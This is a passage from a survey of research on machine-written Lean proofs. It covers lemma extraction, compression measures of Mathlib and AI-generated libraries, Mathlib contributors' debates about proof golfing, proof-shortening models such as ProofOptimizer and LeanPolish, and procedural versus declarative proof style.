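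These lemmas were mined to help automated provers, and such lemmas can be very effective. In *Lemmas*, Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to generate lemmas for problems with a single rule of inference. The lemmas improved several provers and helped solve a problem that no system had solved for twenty years. But a lemma that helps a prover may mean nothing to a person, as Wolfram found with his 49 lemmas.

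### Asking a language model for better lemmas

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, use language models to choose the lemmas, partly because they distrust structural scores. In their view, a score based on length may reward golfing, and a score based on the number of lemmas may reward what they call "fake modularity". They start with a working Lean proof and improve it in four stages:

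1. One model suggests passages worth separating, and a special tactic turns each of them into a theorem of its own.
2. The model proposes more general lemmas based on these theorems.
3. A second model proves the lemmas, using the original passages as a guide.
4. The second model rewrites the main proof to use the lemmas and deletes the temporary theorems.

One of their examples is a problem from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. It concerns compact sets of rational numbers, meaning sets in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The task is to prove that for any sequence of such sets K₀, K₁, K₂, …, there is a compact set of rational numbers that isn't contained in any of them.

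Suppose there were such a sequence. For each n, choose a rational number qₙ within 1/(n + 1) of 0 but not in Kₙ. These numbers together with 0 form a compact set, so some Kₙ must contain them all. But that Kₙ does not contain qₙ, which is a contradiction.

The machine's Lean proof had 86 lines, many of which proved from the definition that the new set is compact. Fu and colleagues first gave this proof to a standard refactoring tool, which also uses a language model. The tool moved that passage into a lemma about this particular set, but the proof still had 84 lines. Proof-Refactor found two lemmas that were more general. The first is that every non-empty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set. The second is that a sequence converges to x if its nth term is always within 1/(n + 1) of x. With the second lemma, the main proof could use an existing Mathlib theorem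 to show that the set is compact, and the total fell to 52 lines.

The standard tool's lemma only moves the difficulty elsewhere, whereas a reader may already know the two general lemmas or could use them again. A program that counts lemmas would barely distinguish the two cases.

Fu and colleagues compared Proof-Refactor with the standard tool on 108 machine proofs of Putnam problems. An AI judge scored the results for structure, readability and other qualities:

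| | Standard tool | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 96 older problems | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Reduction in words, 96 older problems | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Average score, 12 problems from 2025 | 3.96 | 4.27 |
| Reduction in words, 12 problems from 2025 | 8.3% | 4.5% |

On the 2025 problems, the judge preferred the method that shortened the proofs less. The advantage is also uneven. In a further test, which Fu and colleagues describe as measuring improvement over the original proofs, Proof-Refactor gained 0.31 points on average but won on only 39.1% of the problems and lost on 52.2%. The higher average must come from large gains on a minority of proofs. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may reject a useful lemma because it is too specific to the problem. Such a lemma can still make a proof easier to follow, even if nobody uses it again.

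### Do the lemmas mean anything to people?

Ebner and colleagues print seven of their lemmas as examples. Some could appear in a textbook, such as the lemmas that the complement of the complement of x is x and that the empty set has no members. Others are harder to appreciate. One, from a logic puzzle, is that everyone female is from Mars or tells the truth. Another, about intersections of sets, contains a function that ordinary set theory doesn't use. Ebner and colleagues don't explain how they chose the seven, and they don't rate how meaningful the other 12,000 or so are.

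They do compare one result with human mathematics. It comes from an exercise in Garrett Birkhoff's textbook on lattices, which are ordered structures where any two elements x and y have a greatest lower bound f(x, y). We can define x ≤ y as f(x, y) = x. For four elements, the exercise is to show that if a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d ≤ a, then all four are equal. The usual solution relies on two properties of the order, transitivity (if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z) and antisymmetry (if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y).

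Ebner and colleagues wrote a formal proof that used both properties as lemmas, removed the lemmas automatically, and gave the program the 52 terms that remained. It produced this:

```
    if f(y, x) = y and x = f(x, y), then x = y
and if f(y, z) = y and f(x, y) = x, then f(x, z) = x
```

The first line is antisymmetry and the second is transitivity, so the program recovered the textbook's lemmas exactly. But the input came from a proof built around those lemmas. A prover's own proof may not contain the same pattern, and Ebner and colleagues ask which provers produce proofs with such a structure. The program also didn't invent the symbol ≤, so a reader has to recognise the order relation in the equations.

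The program first found a grammar of size 28, but its lemma was cluttered with copies of the assumptions. Removing the clutter to make the lemma legible increased the size to 44, which reversed two thirds of the original reduction in size. A program that chose the smaller grammar would have kept the cluttered lemma.

A large library allows a broader comparison, because the people who wrote it have already decided which statements deserve to be theorems. Fu and colleagues describe REFACTOR (Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a system that trains a neural network to find parts of proofs in the Metamath library that can stand as theorems of their own. Researchers can check such a system's choices against the library's existing theorems. A match would show that the system makes similar choices to people, but not that those choices help anyone understand a proof.

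The most direct human judgement comes from Fu and colleagues, who had people review the results for 28 problems using the same criteria as the AI judge. The reviewers and the judge agreed on which of the two methods did better in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Fu and colleagues don't report the reviewers' scores, so we don't know how often they preferred Proof-Refactor. The ratings also don't test comprehension, and neither Fu and colleagues nor Ebner and colleagues report giving readers the same proof with and without the extracted lemmas to see which version they understood better.

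## Does human mathematics compress better than machine mathematics?

On current evidence, machine-written Lean proofs contain more repetition than human-written ones, counting only repetition that a lemma could have removed. But some of this gap is between Mathlib and all other Lean code, whether people or machines wrote it. One measure of how far whole libraries compress also doesn't distinguish human-written libraries from machine-written ones.

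The comparison bears on the argument in *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) that the mathematics people discover and value is the tiny part of formal mathematics that nested definitions, lemmas and theorems can shorten enormously. If this is right, a program could search for mathematics that compresses in order to find mathematics that people will appreciate.

### Written length and expanded length

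Aksenov and colleagues give the definitions, lemmas and theorems in Mathlib three numbers. The wrapped length is the number of tokens (names and symbols) in the source text. The unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols that remain after replacing every name with what it stands for, then doing the same to the names inside that, and so on. Replacing the name of a lemma brings in its proof as well as its statement. The depth is the longest chain of such replacements. Here is an invented example:

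| Item | Refers to | Unwrapped length | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | three basic symbols | 3 | 1 |
| B | A twice, one basic symbol | 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 | 2 |
| C | B twice, A once | 2 × 7 + 3 = 17 | 3 |

All three items contain three references, but the unwrapped length more than doubles each time.

Their model for this kind of compression is place notation, the ordinary way of writing numbers. In tally marks, 999,999 takes 999,999 symbols. If we add names for ten, a hundred and so on up to 100,000, the same number takes 54 symbols, nine of each kind. Each additional name lets us write numbers ten times as large with at most nine more symbols.

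Whether this works for strings of several letters depends on whether their order matters. Suppose a string has 1,000 letters, each *a* or *b*. If the letters commute, meaning *ab* and *ba* count as the same, the string is determined by how many of each letter it has, such as 620 *a*'s and 380 *b*'s. There are only 1,001 such strings, and six names (for ten, a hundred and a thousand of each letter) reduce them all to 28 symbols or fewer. If the order matters, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and writing them all in 28 symbols or fewer would take more than 50 billion names. Aksenov and colleagues prove more generally that when order matters and the number of named strings of each length grows no faster than a power of that length, the names shorten some strings by at most a constant factor.

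Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics behaves like the first kind of string, because a few well-chosen names shorten it greatly, even though order matters in a formal proof as it does in the second kind. They expect most of formal mathematics, by contrast, to resist compression. Their example is theorems stating that a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is false whatever the truth values of its variables. Researchers believe that the shortest proof for a typical formula of this kind amounts to checking every combination of values, and no lemma would shorten that check.

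### What the Mathlib measurements show

The measured version of Mathlib has about 464,000 items. The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, while the median wrapped length mostly stays between 50 and 120 tokens, down to a depth of about 300. The longest item when unwrapped, a result in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols. Another item has seven tokens and expands to 10⁴⁸ symbols.

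Place notation would lead us to expect this pattern, but worthless mathematics can produce it too. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give what they call the "silliest example" of how fast formal mathematics grows. We start with a few statements, join them in pairs with "and", join the results in pairs, and so on. If we name each new statement, its wrapped length is always three tokens, and its unwrapped length roughly doubles at every level, as in Mathlib. Barkeshli and colleagues offer the example as something nobody would want a machine to report.

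The measurements show that Mathlib is deeply nested, but they can't show that people value it for its nesting. Showing that would require a comparison with mathematics that people don't value, or with human judgements of which theorems are interesting. Aksenov and colleagues measured only Mathlib and leave the study of human judgements to future work.

Unwrapped length also depends on how Lean works internally. Lean adds many references that don't appear in the source text, for example to record what the plus sign means for a given kind of number. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, found that such references make up 74.2% of the total. The second most cited item in their network is the rule that everything equals itself, with 69,580 citations. Their network leaves out many of the items Aksenov and colleagues counted, and its depth is only 84.

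*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, November 2026) directly compares two human-written and four AI-generated libraries, alongside Mathlib. One of its measures is a variant of the ratio of unwrapped to wrapped length, on a logarithmic scale. The human-written libraries scored 42 and 201, and all four AI-generated ones fell in between. Mathlib's subject areas range from 16 to 229. By this measure, human mathematics doesn't compress better than machine mathematics.

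### Repetition inside single proofs

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found a clearer difference by looking inside individual proofs. Aryal randomly chose 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's published library of AI-written mathematics. Aryal compiled the sample, which contains about 36,000 theorems, against the same version of Mathlib used for comparison.

Lean proofs often state intermediate claims with the tactic `have`:

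```lean
theorem double_le (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) :
    a + a ≤ c + c := by
  have h : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂
  exact Nat.add_le_add h h
```

The proof uses the claim `h` twice. Without it, we would have to write out the proof of `h` in both places. If that proof took 10 steps, writing it twice would take 20, whereas proving it once takes 13: 10 for the proof, one to introduce the claim, and one for each use. A claim that is used only once always makes the proof longer, because there is no second copy to avoid.

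Aryal's main measure, realized compression, is the share of a proof's available compression that its own intermediate claims can achieve, ignoring any claims that save nothing. To find the available compression, a program removes every intermediate claim, then looks for repeated passages worth proving once and reusing. Aryal measures compression in bits, where one bit means halving the length. If a proof takes 400 steps without claims, 200 with its own claims and 100 with every worthwhile repetition removed, its claims realize one bit of the two available, or 50%.

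For a whole collection, Aryal adds up the bits over all proofs of at least 10 steps before dividing. The human research projects in this table are formal proofs of particular results, written outside Mathlib:

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized compression | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Same, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Proofs made longer by their claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |
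| Surprise of the text, bits per token | 5.15 | 6.67 | 7.00 |

The claims in OpenAI's proofs save slightly more per proof than those in Mathlib, 0.035 bits against 0.029. They realize a smaller share of the possible compression because about three times as much was available. By Aryal's averages, dropping the useless claims and removing every worthwhile repetition would shorten OpenAI's proofs by only about 10% and Mathlib's by about 2%. A proof 10% shorter would probably not be much easier to follow.

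The last row of the table comes from a simple language model that Aryal trained on Mathlib's source text. It predicts each token from the previous four, and the worse it predicts a text, the more bits per token are needed to encode it. Names account for 76% of the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib, so the model mostly detects unfamiliar names for lemmas and hypotheses, which are poor evidence of how the proofs work.

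### Which differences survived the controls

Aryal reports that several first impressions were wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's mostly because they call automatic tactics such as `omega` more often (21% of the time, against 4%). These tactics often write repeated steps into the proof term that no author could have named. The table therefore gives a separate figure for proofs without automation, where the gap in realized compression narrows from 42 percentage points to 31. Aryal also found no difference in how much compression the two sets of authored claims offer, although OpenAI's had seemed to offer slightly more.

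Another early result was that OpenAI's projects gained more from their own separately stated lemmas than Mathlib did. This held for the first 67 projects but was no longer statistically significant when nearly all of them were included. OpenAI's proofs leave more hypotheses unused than Mathlib's (12% against 8%), but the human research projects leave 14% unused, so this may be normal in research code.

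Longer proofs might be harder to organise well, so Aryal compared proofs of similar size. OpenAI's proofs still realized less compression than Mathlib's in every group from 30 steps up. The human research projects also realized more compression than OpenAI on proofs without automation, where they were no longer distinguishable from Mathlib. But these projects come from only two efforts, so they are a small sample of how people write Lean outside Mathlib.

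The surplus of claims also survived, but it may not be a fault for a reader. Almost all the extra length from claims in OpenAI's proofs comes from claims used exactly once. Aryal's measure treats all such claims as waste. Each one adds a couple of steps, but it can also help the reader see how far the argument has got. Mathlib's contributors evidently find single-use claims useful, since they make up 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib.

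The measure also misses much of what people use lemmas for, because it counts two passages as repeated only if they are identical. For example, the proof of `four_times` applies the lemma `twice` to n and to 2 × n. Without the lemma, the two passages would differ, and Aryal's program would not count them as a repetition. It would miss the doubling lemmas for the same reason. The thesis of Aksenov and colleagues is about these lemmas, and Aryal says measuring them on this scale remains an open problem.

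### Human style or Mathlib's style?

Mathlib is an unusual standard for human mathematics because contributors review, shorten and rewrite proofs before they enter the library, and state lemmas in general form so that others can use them. A proof written only to settle one question isn't meant for reuse. This makes a large difference under Aryal's text model. The parts of human research projects written for later inclusion in Mathlib take 5.15 bits per token, the same as Mathlib itself, while the research projects as a whole take 6.67, only 0.33 less than OpenAI's.

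Asher and Pellegrino ran a similar test on six libraries. The most surprising was CSLib, a human-written computer science library, which a program that scored readability by resemblance to Mathlib would have ranked below all four AI-generated libraries.

The AI-generated libraries also contain more intermediate claims. They have between 0.81 and 3.22 per theorem, while the human-written ones, including Mathlib, have between 0.21 and 0.64. But an archive of one-off proofs that Mathlib's community keeps outside the main library has 0.89 per theorem, the same as the AI-generated library Tau Ceti. People writing one-off proofs therefore seem to structure them much as some machines do.

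Differences in purpose don't fully explain the differences between the libraries. The AI-generated libraries mark between 14% and 37% of their items as private, so no other file can use them. Mathlib marks about 1%, and its archive of one-off proofs 3%. Machine-written lemmas are therefore more often unavailable for reuse, even if they would be useful elsewhere. But Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if an AI drafted some of it. The differences they found may therefore reflect review as much as who wrote the code.

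None of these studies tested readers. Asher and Pellegrino leave open whether their statistics match what reviewers mean by quality, and Aryal describes the results as properties of the proofs and does not judge their mathematical worth. We can conclude that OpenAI's proofs contain more repetition than they need, but not that people would understand them better without it.

### Why a machine may have to produce trivia

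In theory, too, raw machine output should look worse than an edited library, because a proof checker accepts any correct statement, however pointless. This concerns which theorems a machine states, not how it proves them. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used a short script to produce an impressive-looking identity involving the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function, whose content is just 1 + 1 = 2.

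They model mathematics as a set of provable statements, some of which are valuable. The literature records a fraction α of the valuable ones, and a machine with access only to the literature and a perfect checker tries to produce the rest. In the family of cases they analyse, a machine that produces only finitely many trivial statements is guaranteed to find at most α/2 of the valuable ones. If it may produce infinitely many trivial statements, the guarantee rises to 1 − α/2. For example, if the literature records a third of the valuable statements, the two guarantees are one sixth and five sixths.

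The literature is compatible with only statements like the recorded ones being valuable, but also with others being valuable too. The checker can't settle the question, because all the statements are provable. If others are valuable too, a machine that stops looking beyond the record will miss most of the valuable statements. If only statements like the recorded ones are valuable, a machine that keeps looking beyond the record will produce trivia forever, though the trivia can be rare, with at most 1,000 in the first million statements.

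The argument treats value as an unknown set and doesn't explain what makes a statement valuable. Its conclusion also depends on the kind of mathematics. When Li, Han and colleagues applied the argument to the compression model, they found a family of cases with commuting symbols where a machine that is eventually shown every valuable statement can avoid trivia, and cases with non-commuting symbols where trivia are unavoidable. The problem may therefore be milder in practice if human mathematics behaves as though its symbols commute, but the Mathlib data cannot settle whether it does.

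For systems that do produce trivia, they suggest keeping a full archive of the output and a separate, filtered collection for readers. Mathlib is much closer to the filtered collection, so comparing it with everything a machine has produced partly measures the effect of editing. A fairer test would compare Mathlib with machine mathematics that people had selected and revised to the same standard.

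## Does shortening a Lean proof make it easier to read?

Programs can now cut many machine-written Lean proofs to half their length or less, but nobody has shown that readers understand the shorter versions better. People who write Lean also shorten their proofs by hand, partly to make them easier to read, but they disagree about when shortening helps.

### What Mathlib asks of its contributors

Among Lean users, "golfing" means rewriting a working proof to make it as short as possible. A contributor might merge several steps, replace a passage with an existing library lemma, or prove it with an automatic tactic. Mathlib contributors golf often, which may be why its proofs are so short. Aryal found that proofs in human research projects outside Mathlib are as long as OpenAI's.

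Mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide* allows golfing (shortening proofs) as long as readability doesn't suffer, with more leeway for trivial results. Mathlib's statement of values supports "proof golfing, but not overgolfing", and says that a lower line count is not a goal and that a better proof is often longer. The readable Riemann edition seems to reflect the same view. Scripts of 50 lines or more should sketch the argument, in comments if necessary, though this matters less than other items on the reviewers' list.

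In one of the guide's examples, taken from a proof about a limit, the contributor's eight lines stated, among other things, that −b is positive and that log(−b) is negative. The reviewer's three lines combine library theorems about limits and leave out both facts. The guide prefers the shorter version because it is easy to see that the proof mostly chains these theorems together. That is true for readers who know the theorems, but others lose the facts that explain why the theorems apply.

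In another example, the contributor had justified an inequality by combining several named library lemmas, including one for adding two inequalities and one for multiplying an inequality by a non-negative number. The golfed version replaces them with the single tactic `gcongr`, which proves an inequality by comparing the matching parts of its two sides. The inequality stays in the text, so a reader loses very little. A token count does not distinguish this edit, which only shortens a justification, from the previous one, which removes claims.

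A shorter proof is sometimes easier to read because it leaves out obvious steps. The tactic `simp` simplifies a statement using lemmas the library has marked for this purpose, and an author can list every lemma it used. Mathlib's *Library Style Guidelines* advise against this at the end of a proof, unless `simp` is very slow or the proof breaks without the list. The list can run to several lines and obscure the few lemmas that matter, and it stops working when someone renames a lemma in it. However, Lean's reference manual advises against unrestricted `simp` in the middle of a proof, because a change to the library could alter what it leaves for the next step.

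In *What's your workflow to review Mathlib PR's* (metakuntyyy, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Kevin Buzzard says that the best golfs either make a proof much faster to check without making it harder to read, or replace named lemmas with tactics. Saving five characters isn't necessarily progress, and a shorter proof that takes ten seconds to compile is a step backwards.

### One theorem, three proofs

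If m, n and p are natural numbers with m < n < p, then p is at least m + 2. Here is a stepwise proof:

```lean
theorem gap (m n p : Nat) (h₁ : m < n) (h₂ : n < p) : m + 2 ≤ p := by
  have h₃ : m + 1 ≤ n := h₁
  have h₄ : n + 1 ≤ p := h₂
  calc
    m + 2 = (m + 1) + 1 := rfl
    _     ≤ n + 1       := Nat.add_le_add_right h₃ 1
    _     ≤ p           := h₄
```

A golfed proof needs only one line:

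```lean
theorem gap (m n p : Nat) (h₁ : m < n) (h₂ : n < p) : m + 2 ≤ p :=
  Nat.le_trans (Nat.succ_le_succ h₁) h₂
```

An automatic tactic can also do everything:

```lean
theorem gap (m n p : Nat) (h₁ : m < n) (h₂ : n < p) : m + 2 ≤ p := by
  omega
```

If we count every name, number and symbol after the `:=` that opens the proof, the three versions have 49, 6 and 2 tokens.

The theorem is false for fractions, since 0 < ½ < 1 but 1 is less than 0 + 2, so a good test of comprehension is to ask where the proof uses the fact that the numbers are whole. The stepwise proof uses this fact in the lines for `h₃` and `h₄`. No whole number lies strictly between m and m + 1, so if n is greater than m, it is at least m + 1.

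The golfed proof uses the same fact twice without stating it. It supplies `h₁`, which is about `<`, to a lemma about `≤`, and Lean accepts this because it defines m < n as m + 1 ≤ n. This will probably puzzle readers who don't know the definition, but those who do can see at a glance that the whole argument is to add one to both sides of the first inequality and chain the result with the second.

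The reader learns from `omega` only that the theorem is routine whole-number arithmetic. That may be all they want to know if the theorem is a small step in a long proof. The `omega` proof is also the easiest to maintain. If someone changes the natural numbers to integers, it still works, but the other two proofs break because they name lemmas about natural numbers.

### What contributors disagree about

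The mathematician Patrick Massot's proof that a continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous used a chain of five equalities and inequalities, each on its own line. Another contributor, Yury Kudryashov, replaced the chain with a few named lemmas. In *Uglified proof*, Massot (2023) blamed the change on "a very toxic golfing culture" and restored the chain, using newer notation. This made the proof one line longer but left the proof term exactly the same, so a score computed from the proof term would be the same for both versions.

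Kudryashov explained that when he slightly breaks a proof while changing something else, he finds it easier to write a new one than to understand the old one. He hadn't been trying to save space. Heather Macbeth, another contributor, did not think the case was clear-cut. Mario Carneiro wanted a more objective criterion, preferably one that a program could check. He would rank readability third, after compile time and ease of revision.

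The discussion produced two candidates for such a criterion. Anatole Dedecker suggested that a nontrivial proof should set out its steps as a chain if it would otherwise use transitivity at least twice. Macbeth liked this rule and suggested another, counting a proof's named lemmas instead of its characters. On this view `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, is better than `rw [add_comm]` because it is more conceptual, not because it is shorter. Eric Wieser objected that `ring` assumes more about the algebra than `add_comm` does, which makes the theorem harder to generalise later.

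Contributors also disagree about splitting proofs into short lemmas. In *Improving the mathlib style guide* (Hernández, 2022), Filippo Nuccio calls very short proofs a nightmare for newcomers. If a theorem is split into 50 lemmas with equal prominence, each proof is easy, but nothing shows which lemmas contain the important ideas. Carneiro replies that a good proof should have easy steps, because a reader can then follow the argument from the lemmas' statements alone. Andrew Yang, who finds parts of Mathlib tedious for this reason, recommends a long comment that outlines the strategy and identifies the nontrivial lemmas. Adding that comment would worsen the proof's score on any length measure that counts comments.

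Even the maintenance argument for short proofs is disputed. In *Pretty proofs?* (Dvořák, 2022), Yaël Dillies says that short, simple proofs tend to be pretty, and that replacing `simp` with explicit rewrites makes proofs longer and more fragile. Morrison, another contributor, thinks that a long chain of rewrites breaks more often but is easy to repair, whereas a big `simp` call survives small changes but leaves people with little idea how it was meant to work once it breaks. Morrison also says that only a handful of proofs in Mathlib come close to being readable. As a compromise, Morrison would let people freely shorten proofs of under ten lines that contain no real mathematical idea, and would have longer proofs either split or explained in comments.

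These are the opinions of people who use Lean constantly. They are evidence of what different readers want, but not of which version of a proof a typical mathematician would understand better.

### Training a model to shorten proofs

Machine-written proofs have much more to cut. Seed-Prover, an AI system that attempted the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), proved the first problem in 4,357 lines of Lean. Its proof has 16 times as many characters as the informal proof, according to Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in *ProofOptimizer*. They attribute this length to training that rewards a proof only for being correct. Their own system rewards shorter proofs, measuring length in tokens and ignoring comments.

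ProofOptimizer first runs a linter, a simple program that deletes tactics with no effect. It then uses a language model with 7 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues trained this model by expert iteration on 145,000 machine-written proofs, without human examples of simplification. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean rejected the incorrect ones. The model then learned from the shortest correct version if it was at least a fifth shorter than the original. The next round started from the shortened proofs.

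Gu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model by the fraction of the proof it removed, or zero if the result was wrong or longer. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, a single attempt then shortened proofs by 64% on average, up from 49%. But the model's attempts became less varied, so the reduction from the best of 32 attempts fell slightly, from 72% to 71%. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam competition, it fell from 26% to 21%.

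To get the largest reductions, they therefore ran the model trained by expert iteration in several rounds. In each of the first six, the model made 64 attempts to shorten each proof, and the shortest correct result became the starting point for the next round. They then ran two more rounds with 1,024 attempts per proof. They made even more attempts on the IMO proofs.

| | MiniF2F | PutnamBench | Seed-Prover, IMO 2025 |
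|---|---|---|---|
| Number of proofs | 194 | 75 | 4 |
| Average tokens before | 334 | 1,468 | 22,665 |
| Average tokens after | 75 | 811 | 11,737 |
| Average reduction per proof | 87% | 57% | 49% |
| Reduction in total tokens | 78% | 45% | 48% |

The last row is lower because long proofs, which most need shortening, shrank less. The proof of the first IMO problem still has 20,506 tokens after shortening.

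Most of the shortened proofs were also faster to check. Of the 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 sped up by more than 10% and 22 by more than 50%. Of the 194 MiniF2F proofs, 114 sped up by more than 10% and 56 by more than 50%. But some proofs became much slower, usually because the model had replaced an efficient method with a shorter one, such as trying every possible value of a variable. Readers may also dislike this change, because checking every case often doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

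Gu and colleagues then ran the same procedure but scored proofs by Lean's measure of computing effort instead of by length. This removed the slow proofs, and 138 of the MiniF2F proofs sped up by more than 10%. The resulting proofs were only slightly longer than before, so length and checking time mostly improve together.

Gu and colleagues also found that a prover trained on shortened proofs did about 2% better on MiniF2F than one trained on the originals, so shorter proofs seem to be better training data. They say that excessive length makes proofs hard for people to understand, but they didn't test this on anyone.

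### Scores other than length

Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a model of the same size on three separate scores:

- Length is the number of tactics, and lower is better.
- Dependencies is the number of different outside lemmas that the proof names, and lower is again better. Ahuja and colleagues credit the idea to Macbeth.
- Modularity is the number of intermediate goals that the proof sets up and proves separately. Here higher is better, and a set of rules excludes the most trivial goals.

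For each score, the model repeatedly rewrites proofs and learns to produce versions that score better. Its input includes the relevant lemmas, the proof state after each tactic, and a plain-language description of the proof. Ahuja and colleagues tested it on human-written proofs from research projects. The table shows the average improvement per proof from the best of 16 attempts. Their earlier system, the first ImProver, prompts the general-purpose model GPT-4o. In this comparison, GPT-5 did not receive the lemmas, proof states or descriptions.

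| | Tactics removed | Named lemmas removed | Intermediate goals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| First ImProver | 0.355 | 0.047 | 0.088 |
| ImProver 2 | 0.330 | 0.206 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.120 |

ImProver 2 does well for its size, but it removes only a third of a tactic per proof on average and shortens about one proof in eight. It removes 0.016 tactics per proof in Mathlib, compared with 1.283 in a physics library. Large reductions like ProofOptimizer's therefore depend on the original proofs being bloated.

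One of their examples shows why a higher modularity score may not help a reader. The theorem is that one system of logic is weaker than another, and the original proof applied a library lemma and left the rest to automation. The new version has two intermediate claims. The first is that the first system's axioms are all axioms of the second, which is why the theorem holds. The other is that if so, the first system is weaker, which only restates the library lemma for this case. Both claims raise the score, but a reader learns something new about the proof only from the first.

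A proof's dependency score can improve just because the proof no longer names the lemmas it uses. As Ahuja and colleagues point out, a call to `simp` can use many lemmas without naming any. They describe all three scores as "proxies rather than reviewer-validated measures of subjective proof quality", and did not ask Mathlib's maintainers which versions they preferred.

### What disappears when a proof gets shorter

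In *LeanPolish*, Bourigault (2026) recorded each edit that a proof-shortening program made, so we can see which edits shortened the proofs. Wherever a tactic finishes a goal, the program, which contains no language model, tries a fixed list of 15 alternatives and takes the first shorter one that works. It also deletes unused claims and tactics that do nothing, and tries to merge claims that are nearly the same.

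One pass removed 19.7% of the tokens from machine-written MiniF2F proofs, and repeating it until nothing changed removed 27.5%. The repeated version beat every combination with a language model that Bourigault tried on these problems. On a sample of Mathlib, one pass removed only 0.27%.

Of about 33,000 edits, 52% were deletions and 48% replaced one tactic with another. Fewer than 1% merged similar claims into a more general one, so the program found almost no new structure. Deleting material the proof never uses probably helps readers, but whether a new tactic helps depends on what it replaces.

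Bourigault therefore added a rule protecting explicit reasoning. The program may not use automation to replace a single step that names a lemma, splits the proof into cases or sets out a calculation. A language model trained on the program's edits often broke this rule. On 12 machine-written proofs of Putnam problems, 526 of the 753 edits that used tactics from the list did so, commonly by replacing an explicit term with automation. Enforcing the rule reduced the total saving from 3.65% to 2.38%, so about a third of the saving came from edits that the rule forbids. Many of these edits probably hid a reason that the original proof had given. Bourigault does not claim that the shortened proofs are more readable.

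Other recent tools also focus on properties a computer can measure. *AXLE* (2026) includes a program that removes unused steps until it finds no more to remove. *Lean Refactor* (2026) balances length against compile time and compatibility with different versions of Lean, and *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) works on a benchmark of 60 refactoring tasks.

### Which versions do Lean users prefer?

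Mathlib's review records provide some indirect evidence. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) collected 218 theorems and other items that contributors revised during review. AI judges scored the first and accepted versions separately for qualities such as clear structure and good use of the library. Depending on the model, they scored the accepted version higher in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, although rerunning a judge changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts.

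In one case, the author had proved a result already in Mathlib, and the final version replaced the proof with a one-line reference to that result. The shorter proof is clearly better here because it reuses known work. But Caldwell doesn't report how often the accepted version was the shorter one, so we can't tell whether a token count would have matched the reviewers' decisions as well as the judges did.

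Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* They translated proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into Lean, with a separate step for each of Euclid's claims. An earlier translation, LeanEuclid, often uses one automatic tactic to cover several of Euclid's sentences. In 127 blind reviews, reviewers preferred the step-by-step proofs 2.89 times as often as LeanEuclid's. The step-by-step proofs also compiled at least 33 times as fast.

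This is evidence against heavy automation when readers want to follow a particular argument. But Mao and colleagues were testing how faithfully the proofs follow Euclid, and the two translations differ in more than length. They also asked reviewers for preferences and did not test their understanding. No published experiment seems to have tested whether Lean users understand a long proof or its shortened version better.

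## Do declarative styles and better ordering make formal proofs legible?

A declarative proof states what each step establishes, so people can follow it without running it in a proof assistant. The reviewers who preferred step-by-step translations of Euclid chose this style. Programs can also rearrange a proof's steps into an order that should be easier to follow, but the scores they use to compare orders depend on assumptions about readers' memory.

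### Commands and claims

The other main style is procedural. Here is a procedural proof that if a divides both b and c, it also divides b + c:

```lean
theorem dvd_sum (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a ∣ b) (h₂ : a ∣ c) : a ∣ b + c := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h₁
  obtain ⟨m, rfl⟩ := h₂
  rw [← Nat.mul_add]
  apply Nat.dvd_mul_right
```

Each line is a command. The first two replace b with a × k and c with a × m, so the goal becomes showing that a divides a × k + a × m. The third rewrites this sum as a × (k + m). None of these expressions appears in the proof, so the reader has to work them out.

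A declarative proof of the same theorem includes them:

```lean
theorem dvd_sum (a b c : Nat) (h₁ : a ∣ b) (h₂ : a ∣ c) : a ∣ b + c := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ : ∃ k, b = a * k := h₁
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ : ∃ m, c = a * m := h₂
  have h : b + c = a * (k + m) := by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]
  exact ⟨k + m, h⟩
```

The third line now contains the whole idea. If a library change broke its `rw` command, someone could replace the command without changing the argument.

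In *Proof Style*, Harrison compares reading a procedural proof to replaying a chess game in one's head from a list of moves. An author can add comments that give the intermediate results, like the diagrams in a chess book, but Lean checks only the claims in a declarative proof, not the comments. Procedural proofs are easier to follow in Lean's editor, which displays the current goal after each command.

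### From Mizar to Isar

The declarative style goes back to Mizar, a proof assistant that Andrzej Trybulec began developing in Poland in the 1970s. Mizar proofs use words such as "let", "assume" and "thus". For each claim, the author cites the earlier facts it follows from, but not the method for deriving it. Mizar has to find the derivation itself, and its automation is fairly weak, so authors have to take small steps.

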